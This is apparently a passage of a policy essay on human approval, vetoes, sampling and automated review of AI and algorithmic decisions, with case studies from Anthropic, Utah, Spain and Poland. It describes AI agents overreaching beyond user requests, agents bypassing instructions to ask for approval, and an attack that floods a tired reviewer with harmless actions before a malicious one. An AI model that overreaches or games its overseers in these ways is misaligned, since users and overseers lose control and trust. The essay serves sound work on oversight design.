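For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers watched their agents work, but they also set limits beforehand, planned tasks with the agent and reviewed the results. Counting interruptions misses most of that effort. The developers also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and the researchers conclude that they aimed for "efficient, not perfect" oversight.

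The habits of programmers are weak evidence about what benefits officers would do with a veto. Anthropic notes that people can test and compare code before releasing it, whereas in some other fields checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it. A benefits officer can't test a decision to refuse a claim the way a programmer tests code.

Most importantly, the study doesn't measure how much harm users prevented. It reports how often they stepped in but not how many harmful actions they missed, so it can't show what share of harmful actions either approval or intervention catches. Anthropic nevertheless advises policymakers against requiring humans to approve every action, arguing that such rules create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

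Anthropic has a commercial interest in that advice. It sells Claude Code, which is worth more to customers if it can work for longer without waiting for them, and a legal duty to approve every step would remove much of that advantage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that most individual and team subscriptions will default to a mode that replaces most approval requests with a second AI system, which checks each action and blocks those it judges dangerous. This interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and the study discusses many of its own weaknesses. But to support the advice, Anthropic would have to show that users who intervene catch at least as many harmful actions as users who approve each step, for instance by planting harmful actions in both kinds of session and comparing how many are caught.

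## The case for choosing the power by the stakes

A third view is that an agency should require approval for decisions that are irreversible, large or uncertain, and rely on a veto or a later review for the rest.

### Criteria for sorting decisions

For decisions that nobody reads in time, approval does less damage than a veto once p, the share that are wrong, passes a threshold set by the cost of delay (D) and the harm of a mistake (H):

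p > D / (D + H)

If wrongly ending a payment does 50 times as much harm as delaying a correct ending, approval is worth requiring when more than one proposal in 51 is wrong. If wrongly making a payment does only half as much harm as delaying a correct one, more than two proposals in three would have to be wrong for approval to be worth requiring.

Irreversibility raises H. Let L be the harm if nobody ever corrects the mistake, r the share of that harm a correction would undo, and f the chance that somebody finds the mistake in time to correct it. Then

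H = L × (1 − f × r)

If a correction would undo 90% of the harm but the agency finds only half of its mistakes, 55% of the harm remains on average. If the agency finds nine mistakes in ten, 19% remains. So even a decision the agency could easily reverse belongs with the serious ones if nobody is likely to notice the error.

H is also higher when one person loses a lot or one decision affects many people. The value of p may be high for an unusual claim and unknown for new software. When p is unknown, an agency can require approval at first and relax the rule once it has a record of how often the software makes mistakes.

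Software can most easily sort decisions by the type of action, but the type is a poor guide to the stakes. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of AI agents that operate ordinary computer programs, that a single click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. At the benefits agency, changing one line of an address might fix a spelling mistake or send a claimant's letters to a stranger.

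### Six decisions at the benefits agency

The table applies these criteria to six decisions that the agency's system could make.

| Decision | If it is wrong | If it has to wait | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a missing document | The claimant sends a paper that nobody needed | The claim stalls | Later review of a sample |
| Pay a new claim | The agency overpays and may recover part of the money | The claimant may miss the rent | Later review of a sample |
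| Cut a weekly payment by up to $10 | The claimant is a few dollars short until someone corrects it | The agency overpays slightly | Veto during the 24-hour hold, with notice to the claimant |
| Refuse a new claim | Someone entitled to money goes without it | A claimant who doesn't qualify gets the letter later | Approval, with a deadline for the officer |
| End an existing payment | Someone loses the income they live on | The agency overpays until an officer decides | Approval |
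| Change the matching rule for all claims | Thousands of people get wrong decisions in a day | The old rule stays in use | Approval by a manager, after a trial on old claims |

Under this scheme, an officer would have to approve the refusal of the woman whose wage record was wrong. The officer would still need enough time to catch the mistake.

If four of the agency's 50 officers check random samples, the other 46 have 20,700 minutes a day between them. If the system proposes 2,000 refusals a day as well as the 1,000 endings, those officers can spend almost seven minutes on each proposal, compared with 34 seconds per claim when officers must approve all 40,000. If cautious managers added another 7,000 decisions to the approval list, the time for each would fall to about two minutes.

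A manager would still be able to stop the system, whatever class a decision falls into. The Singapore Consensus, an international report on AI safety research, lists interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles for managing AI agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026).

### Approval at checkpoints

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, launched by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) in January 2026, describes continuous human oversight of everything agents do as "impractical at scale". It advises organisations that use AI agents to judge the risk of each use instead and define checkpoints at which a human must approve. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, though organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions.

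IMDA divides risk into impact and likelihood. Impact depends on how much error is tolerable in the field, what data and outside systems the AI agent can access, whether it can change records or only read them, and how easily someone could reverse the changes. Likelihood rises with the complexity of the task, the agent's freedom to plan its own work and its exposure to untrusted systems.

The framework suggests human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own checkpoints, such as for purchases above a certain amount.

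IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include sending communications and making payments. A benefits agency that copied this list would need human approval for nearly everything it does, and its officers would again have only 34 seconds for each claim. A mistaken payment is also easier to correct than a payment wrongly ended. The agency would have to apply the criteria to its own decisions, as the framework's risk assessment allows.

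In a May 2026 revision, IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, sorted its own staff's IT support requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. Its AI agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a selection of them every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent finds the likely cause and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. The agent takes no part in the last 10%, which includes security changes.

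The example shows how hard it is to judge reversibility. Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible, and an engineer can issue another password in a minute. But if an impostor asked for the reset, they may have read the owner's email by then. A review two weeks later can't undo that, so the classification is safe only if the agent reliably checks who is asking.

OpenAI built a similar division into Operator, an agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf. It released Operator in January 2025 and merged it into ChatGPT agent that July. Operator asked for confirmation before significant steps such as placing an order or sending an email. It refused some tasks, including bank transactions and decisions on job applications. On sensitive sites, such as email services, it used a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise closely and paused the agent if the user left the page.

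When a person has the power to stop a system, the system usually runs until they use it. Watch mode reversed that default, because Operator halted unless someone stayed. Train drivers have long used a pedal or handle that works the same way. This device proves that a person is present, but not that they are paying attention.

Dayos and OpenAI both reserved some actions for people, so that an agent could not take them even with approval. That makes sense when a mistake would be grave and the human couldn't judge the agent's proposal well enough to catch it, because a human sign-off would then offer little protection.

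### From prior to later review in Utah

Utah is using stages to find out how much review an AI system needs. Doctronic, a health technology company, has an AI system that decides whether to renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows this for 12 months without the usual licence. The system may renew a drug only if it is on a fixed list and a licensed provider has already prescribed it, and each renewal must be for 30, 60 or 90 days. If a prescription database shows a newer dose or schedule, the case goes to a human provider. Utah can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

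Utah's pilot began in January 2026. According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, a physician must review renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. The law firm Dinsmore writes in *The Chatbot Will See You Now* that the first stage instead covers 250 renewals in each class of drug, and that physicians will later check a random sample of about 10%. Utah starts with approval and moves to a review that can lead only to reversal, and physicians never have a set window in which to veto a decision.

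The criteria conflict for prescription renewals. A wrong renewal can injure a patient, which favours requiring a physician's approval first. But a patient whose renewal is delayed may run out of medicine, so a physician's failure to respond can also cause harm. The patient already takes the drug, which lowers the risk of reviewing the renewal later. The patient also receives at least a month's supply, so a physician who finds a mistake within days can stop most of the doses, though that is too late if a new drug interaction makes the first one dangerous.

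TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's results after five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

For every 1,000 requests, that means about 65 renewals that a physician would have held back for more information. Under later review, those 65 would reach the pharmacy before a physician reviewed them. They are not all mistakes, since some patients' results may have come back normal. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in a status report that it knew of no serious safety incidents and that Doctronic rated the disagreements between the system and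 physicians no higher than "minor-to-moderate risk". The office also had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

The first stage is too small to rule out rare errors. Even if physicians reviewed 250 renewals and found no serious mistakes, the true rate of serious mistakes could be as high as 1.2%, because a system with that rate would make none in 250 cases about 5% of the time (0.988²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 1,250 cases without a serious mistake, this upper limit falls to about 0.24%. Both figures assume that physicians recognise every serious mistake. If one renewal in 400 could kill someone, even 1,250 successes would be weak grounds for giving up approval.

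### Automated decisions with a right to contest

The United Kingdom has relaxed its data protection rules on fully automated decisions. Previously, an organisation could make a significant decision about someone entirely by automated means only if a contract required it, a law authorised it or the person explicitly consented. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows such decisions more widely but keeps tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and have a person intervene if they ask.

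The Act therefore sorts decisions partly by the data they use, which is a poor measure of what is at stake. A refusal based on wages and one based on a medical file can leave two claimants short of the same rent money. Yet an agency could make the wage-based refusal automatically and leave the claimant to object. For the woman with the wrong wage record, objecting could only reverse the refusal after it was made, and some claimants may never object.

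Under the Act, a decision still counts as entirely automated if a human took part without any meaningful involvement, so an organisation can't escape the safeguards by having an officer click "approve" on everything. But someone then has to establish whether the officer's involvement was meaningful.

### Evidence that the oversight works

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people are often unable to do what such policies expect of them. The policies can then make a faulty system look acceptable, because a human appears to be in charge. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to support their plans for human oversight with empirical evidence. The public would review the case before an agency could adopt the algorithm.

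Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite Green and make the same complaint about AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They write that developers and deployers rarely ask whether effective oversight of a given system is possible.

An agency can sort decisions by their stakes to find where it most needs human judgment, but sorting doesn't show whether its officers would judge well. Green's requirement addresses that second question. Suppose the benefits agency plants 100 wrong proposals to end benefits among the real ones, and its officers block 60. If one in 20 of the 1,000 real proposals each day is wrong, then at that rate officers miss 20 of the 50 mistakes, and 20 people a day wrongly lose their income even though a human approved every decision. The agency must then improve the review or the system, or give the whole decision back to officers, rather than just cite the approval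 step as a safeguard.

Utah's figures would not meet this standard because they measure how often physicians agreed with the system, not how often they would notice a wrong recommendation. A careless reviewer who accepted everything would have had an agreement rate of 100%. Physicians asked for more in 9% of cases, which suggests that they were reading, and planted errors would show how well they were doing so.

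One reply to Green is that agencies seldom prove that their existing procedures work either, and that demanding proof only of new ones could preserve a slow and error-prone office. This objection is strong if the new procedures must be perfect, but much weaker if the agency only has to show that officers make fewer serious mistakes with the system than without it. Showing that requires a trial on old or planted cases, which a large agency can afford.

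### Small changes that add up

Critics of sorting decisions by their stakes object that it treats each decision separately, while harm can build up across them. Suppose a rounding error cuts the weekly payments of 20,000 claimants by $10 each. Every cut is small and reversible, so none needs approval. After a year each claimant has lost $520 and the group has lost $10.4 million. The agency can pay the money back, but some of these people will have fallen behind on their rent.

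A mistake can also affect later decisions. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents a stock figure, which leads to orders for too much or too little stock elsewhere in the supply chain. Each order looks reasonable to anyone who sees only that order.

Supporters can answer by setting limits on totals. The agency could require approval once the changes to one person's payments pass $50 in three months. That limit alone would be a poor safeguard, because all 20,000 cases of the rounding error would reach the officers together in the sixth week. A second limit, on the number of similar changes in a day, would work better because it would send the whole batch to a manager on the first day as one large decision.

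Limits on totals protect only against effects that somebody thought to count. An agency might automate one routine task after another, each with good results, until it no longer employs anyone who can decide a claim without the system. No single step would be irreversible, and a limit on payments would not detect the loss. An expiry date for the whole scheme offers some protection, since someone then has to decide whether to continue. Utah's agreement with Doctronic expires after 12 months, and Doctronic must request any extension before then.

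AI use can still expand faster than it is reviewed. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher, warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after adoption without the scrutiny it faced at the start. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah had also begun pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI by October 2026.

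### Who decides what counts as low-risk

Whoever sorts the decisions also controls which ones humans see. In Utah, Doctronic's own proposal, which the state attached to the agreement, describes refills as a "lower risk patient encounter", and the company benefits if the state accepts that description. The Associated Press reports in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the federal drug regulator has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

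The state's Medical Licensing Board disputes the classification. In April 2026 it urged Utah to suspend the pilot, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The board argued that a renewal involves clinical judgment about doses, side effects and new drug interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) called the pilot a controlled test and pointed out that a physician still reviewed every refill. Physician review answers the worry about the first stage, but the dispute is about the later stages.

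The agreement also protects physicians from certain disciplinary action if their only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. Once prior review ends, a prescription can therefore carry the name of a physician who has not looked at it.

The problem is worse when the system classifies its own decisions. If officers saw only the refusals that the benefits system marked as doubtful, the faulty match of wage records would cause a wrong refusal and also keep officers from seeing it.

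An agency can avoid this by sorting decisions by their effect on the claimant, so that every refusal needs approval, however confident the system is. IMDA advises organisations to enforce approvals through software controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a written instruction to ask first. Fixed rules have gaps too. In IMDA's account of CodeBuddy, a programming agent made by the Chinese company Tencent, a user might give standing permission for a harmless command that fetches a document. A later command could begin the same way and then write an unexpected file, so CodeBuddy also uses automated review and can ask for approval again.

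Random checks and seeded tests in the low-risk class can show whether it contains serious mistakes, but they don't stop a manager with a backlog from moving refusals into that class to save time. To prevent that, the agency would have to treat any change to the classification as a high-stakes decision and require approval from someone who isn't responsible for the backlog. Utah's medical board could have filled that role, but it says it learned of the agreement only afterward. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that the state declined to end the pilot.

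## Does approval stay real when decisions are many?

How well an agency's officers read the decisions that need their approval depends partly on how many there are.

### Thirty-one seconds per claim

If breaks and meetings take half an hour of each officer's day, the 34 seconds that the benefits agency's 50 officers have for each claim shrink to 31.5:

50 × 7 × 3,600 ÷ 40,000 = 31.5

In that time an officer has to open the claim, find the wage record and compare two addresses. To give every claim ten minutes, the agency would need about 952 officers, 19 times as many as it has.

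The 50 officers could instead spend ten minutes on each of 2,100 claims, or 5.25% of the total. If they pick those claims at random and a ten-minute check catches 90% of wrong decisions, they stop 0.9 × 5.25%, or about 4.7%, of the day's wrong decisions. Checking this sample carefully therefore stops more mistakes than hurried approval only if a hurried look catches fewer than 4.7% of them. Hurried approval stops more if officers notice even one wrong decision in 20.

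The comparison leaves out two advantages of the sample. An officer with ten minutes per file may find the cause of a mistake, which might allow hundreds of refusals to be corrected, while an officer who sends a file back after 31.5 seconds may never learn the cause. The agency could also pick files that look doubtful instead of random ones. However, the 37,900 claims outside the sample must either wait or take effect unread.

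Officers don't have to spend the same time on each file, either. If they could clear 38,000 simple claims in 20 seconds each, they would have a little over four minutes for each of the other 2,000. But they would have to recognise a simple claim in 20 seconds, and the claim from the woman whose wage record is wrong looks simple.

### A dangerous command among routine requests

A seeded test can measure how often a hurried officer catches a bad decision, which arithmetic can't. In August 2026 Anthropic published a seeded test on approval of an AI agent's actions. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded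 whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated review, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. Requiring every command to pass both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

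Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more requests. The share blocked by automated review stayed about the same throughout. At 31.5 seconds a file, a benefits officer reaches the fiftieth claim in 26 minutes and has 750 left that day. If the officer's catch rate then stayed at 5%, having the officer approve every claim would be barely better than checking a random sample.

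Fatigue can't be the main reason the overall catch rate was low, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Shorter queues alone would probably not have raised the catch rate much above 17%. Some testers may not have understood the command, or may have seen a refusal as getting in the way of the job they were paid for. Fatigue may not fully explain the decline either. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared, and people who get through more than 50 requests in a session may be those who read each one less closely to begin with.

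The most important limit is the test environment. The testers weren't protecting their own code, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and people with something to lose might read more carefully. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether people become more alert after they catch one, as an officer might after finding a faulty match.

Anthropic was also evaluating a product it sells, and tested it on clearly dangerous commands. Automated review did worse in Anthropic's earlier tests, where the harm was less obvious. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

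Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose the mode, so they may have used manual approval for riskier tasks. The harm was also graded by an AI model. The figures are consistent with the experiment, but they support it less strongly than the gap between them suggests.

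A high volume of requests can also weaken approval because people tire of them and turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A benefits officer usually can't turn off the requests, but clicking "approve" without opening the file has the same effect.

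### Refusing a plan and refusing a step

Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. People may be more attentive when asked less often, but these rates alone don't establish that.

The two requests differ in more than their number, though. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, while a single command may mean little to someone who doesn't know why the agent wants to run it. A plan also comes when changing course is still easy. Users often have preferences about how to do a task, so they may reject a safe plan because they want a different one. The 39% therefore includes ordinary editing, and neither figure measures how many harmful plans or commands users let through.

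Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. How closely practitioners scrutinized an agent's actions varied with the importance of the task, time pressure, their trust in the agent and the possible consequences. The researchers recommend that permission systems let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. They also warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

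The benefits agency could ask for approval of the rule it uses to match records, since a person can form an opinion about a rule. A manager who sees a proposal to match wage records by name and date of birth alone might well ask what happens when two people share both. An officer who sees one of the resulting refusals has to work back to that question from a single file. The agency would still need to check individual cases, because even a sensible rule can give the wrong result when a record is wrong.

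### Approval over a short day

In another experiment that month, people did much better at refusing an agent's proposals. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and similar tasks. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's request, and seven went beyond it, which Yan calls overreach, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

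One group approved or refused each action. A second group had automated review, in which a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Rules written by the user |
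|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on permissions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After Yan adjusted for the different actions and their order, rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). Rules also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

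The rules failed mainly because people left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when asked, they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133. Yet people in all three groups reported having a lot of control. "Never" would have blocked all the overreach involving private information without stopping anything the user needed, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. They didn't know that in advance, so "ask" seemed the safe choice.

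The automated review in this study worked differently from Anthropic's. The model referred ten actions to participants, including all seven that were overreach, and participants approved nearly half of the overreach. If the model had blocked those ten actions instead of asking, it would have stopped all the overreach, along with three actions that the user needed.

Approval worked better in Yan's study than in Anthropic's test, where people caught 13.6%, but the two figures measure different things. Yan's participants only had to supervise, the requests were in plain language, and more than a third of them were overreach. Anthropic's testers were trying to do coding work and saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. People probably look harder for overreach when they keep finding it. Overreach also isn't always harmful. In the group that approved each action, 30 of 34 people allowed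 the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. If that call is excluded, the group blocked about 68% of the overreach.

Yan's study therefore shows that people can use approval well over a short series of understandable requests. It can't show what happens after hundreds of requests, since nobody answered more than 18. The study also used a fictional day, and Yan added some participants to the group with rules after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them. The benefits office has a long queue and rare mistakes, like Anthropic's test, and uses plain language, like Yan's study.

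### When more requests mean less safety

If attention runs out, an agency might protect more people by asking its officers about fewer decisions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model of this. A filter gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a human reviewer, who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate. If ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

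r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every problem in the first 25 requests. After that, the chance of catching a problem falls by two percentage points with each request, to 60% at the 45th and a minimum of 20% at the 65th.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. If the filter refers too few actions, dangerous ones pass without review, but if it refers too many, the reviewer is worn out by the time a dangerous one arrives.

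| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the filter refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the filter chose actions at random, referring everything would be safest, because each extra request would still give the reviewer at least a 20% chance of catching a dangerous action that would otherwise pass. Asking about fewer actions helps only when the filter mostly removes harmless ones, because these use up attention that the reviewer needs later. The same condition decides whether officers should choose which claims to open.

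In the model, an attacker can also exploit a tired reviewer by sending 50 harmless actions before a malicious one. If the filter refers 88% of harmless actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the reviewer has already handled 44 requests when the malicious one arrives. That request is 20 past the reviewer's limit, and the chance of approving it is 40%. If the filter refers only 26% of harmless actions, that chance stays at zero until the attacker sends about 100 of them. At about 250, the chance is 80% with either filter.

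These results come from a simulation, as Turan says, and nobody measured the fatigue curve on people. The "dangerous" labels are one person's judgment, and three AI-simulated reviewers agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. The most doubtful assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches everything. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in their sessions, so a shorter queue would not have prevented most of their misses. Still, the model gives an agency good reason to measure its officers' catch rate at several points in the day instead of assuming that more referrals are safer.

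### Spanish police and the VioGén score

Government offices rarely plant errors to test whether officials catch them, so most evidence about officials concerns how often they depart from a computer's assessment. Since 2007 Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has attacked his partner or former partner will attack her again. An officer fills in a form about matters such as weapons, threats and jealousy. The software converts the answers into a risk level, which determines the woman's protection, from follow-up calls at the lowest level to 24-hour surveillance at the highest.

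The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation, cites officials who say police accept the algorithm's score about 95% of the time. The figure is widely repeated but may come from a single measurement. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) attributes it to a 2014 study. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an audit conducted from outside the ministry, gives the same number. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that Eticas relied on limited data.

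Whether accepting 95% of scores is good practice depends on how many are right, and some have been badly wrong. In January 2022 Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband regularly beat her. VioGén rated her risk as low, the officers accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Seven weeks later her husband killed her. Neighbours and staff at her children's school said the police had not interviewed them, and the school staff said they had seen signs of trouble. The score rested on the little information the officers had collected, so a longer look at the same form might not have helped.

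The Times also examined judicial reports on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after a VioGén assessment. The system had rated 55 of them, or 56%, as at negligible or low risk. About 83% of all active cases had those ratings, so women with low scores do seem less likely to be killed, although the two figures cover different periods. The Interior Ministry objects that some of the women were killed more than a year after their first assessment, and others by a different partner. The figures show that officers accepted low scores for many women in danger, but not how many of those women a more attentive officer would have recognised as being at risk.

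The number of decisions per officer can't fully explain the high acceptance. Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), which sets out the current procedure, reports more than 7.1 million assessments since 2007 and 31,352 police users. That averages about 13 assessments per user a year. The work isn't spread evenly, and a police union told the Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. Still, few officers can have faced anything like 800 files a day.

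The rules partly explain the 95%. Under the instruction, the officer makes the final decision but may only raise the system's result. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues describe the same restriction in the earlier version of VioGén. An officer who thought a score was too high had to accept it, so the 95% includes any such cases. The restriction makes sense because a score that is too low can lead to a death, while one that is too high wastes police time. But the protective measures for each level are compulsory, so an officer who raises a score also creates work for an overstretched unit.

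A second human reviewer doesn't necessarily make an independent judgment. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman asked a court near Seville for a restraining order after VioGén, the system Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, had rated her risk as negligible. The judge refused, citing that rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, her husband killed her. Both the police and the judge could have departed from the score, but the judge used it as evidence.

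The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the new version, VioGén 2, requires more information and can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk. Those changes may improve the score, but they don't make officers more likely to question it. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, suggested to the Times that people should record their own decision before they see the computer's. If the benefits agency did this, an officer would have to examine the wage record without knowing that the system had recommended refusing the claim. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so the agency could do it only for a short list of decisions.

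### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Poland's job centres gave officials an even narrower role. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska, describes how the centres used a computer-based interview from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. According to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, profile I covered 2% of the unemployed, profile II 65% and profile III 33%. The institute writes that the rules made it difficult to change a person's profile and that in many cases the profile blocked access to particular kinds of help.

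If the rules make a change difficult, a low rate of changes is weak evidence about whether officials are paying attention. A counsellor could know that a profile was wrong and still leave it in place. In that case, approval fails because the counsellor lacks authority, and more time would not help.

The counsellors kept some discretion earlier in the process. For the question about a person's main obstacle to returning to work, they had to decide which of 22 preset answers fitted what the person had said. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its preset answers from the unemployed, to prevent abuse, so the person best placed to notice a wrong entry couldn't see it. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, studied statistics from 100 labour offices and called for a right to appeal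 against the category.

The human judgment therefore came before the score, as it does in VioGén, where an officer decides which answers the evidence supports. An agency that checks only whether officials override the result would miss that judgment, so it should also check whether two officials who interview the same person would enter the same answers.

### Screeners who caught wrong scores

Officials don't always follow the computer. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analysed a software fault that accidentally created a seeded test in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the risk to the children. The tool marked some high-scoring cases for mandatory investigation, and workers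 needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating them.

The fault gave some of the tool's inputs wrong values, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. The researchers later recalculated the correct scores. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. They had used information other than the score to recognise that these children were at greater risk.

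The investigations support the workers' judgment. Among the cases they sent on, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families in the same score range.

Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that the tool marked as mandatory to investigate, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. This difference is small but in the right direction, and for most displayed scores the researchers found no clear sign that workers corrected overestimates. Having to ask a supervisor may have discouraged some workers from dropping a case. They may also have preferred an unnecessary visit to a missed case of abuse.

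De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers' access to other information was important. The workers heard the call and could look up the family's records directly, even when the tool had read those records wrongly. They had time to do so, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people who start the job with a score in front of them would do as well, so the finding may not last, even in the same office, as experienced staff leave.

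The workers also made relatively few decisions. The study covers 11,802 reports over three years, or about 11 a day for the whole hotline. This count excludes cases in which the law or an open investigation left the worker no choice. The real workload was therefore higher, but still far below 40,000 claims.

The hotline workers also had to decide about each call themselves, with the score as one piece of evidence, whereas the benefits officer is given a finished refusal to approve. For serious decisions, an agency could follow the hotline more closely by showing the officer the claimant's own account and the original wage record before the system's proposal.

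The main limitation is that the researchers looked back at real cases and could not vary the conditions, so they can't separate the effect of experience from that of time or information. The corrected score is also only a better estimate of risk, and it can still be wrong about a particular family. Even so, the study shows that poor review is not inevitable when a person works with a computer.

### What people still control under automated review

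When there are too many decisions for people to read, an organisation can have a second AI system review them. In Anthropic's version, a fast filter first checks any action that could do real damage and errs on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, a slower check reasons through the case. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions, the fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the two steps together wrongly blocked 0.4%. The second system is shown the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

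If 400 of the benefits agency's 40,000 daily decisions were wrong, and such a filter performed as automated review did in Anthropic's earlier tests, it would stop 332 wrong decisions and 158 correct ones. The officers would have 490 files to review each day, with about 43 minutes for each. The other 68 wrong decisions would take effect without an officer seeing them. Without the filter, officers hurrying through all 40,000 decisions would miss 346 wrong ones if they caught 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did.

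These rates come from software work and might not hold for benefit claims. Automated review might also repeat the first system's mistake in matching wage records. To catch such mistakes, it needs different information, such as a separate address register.

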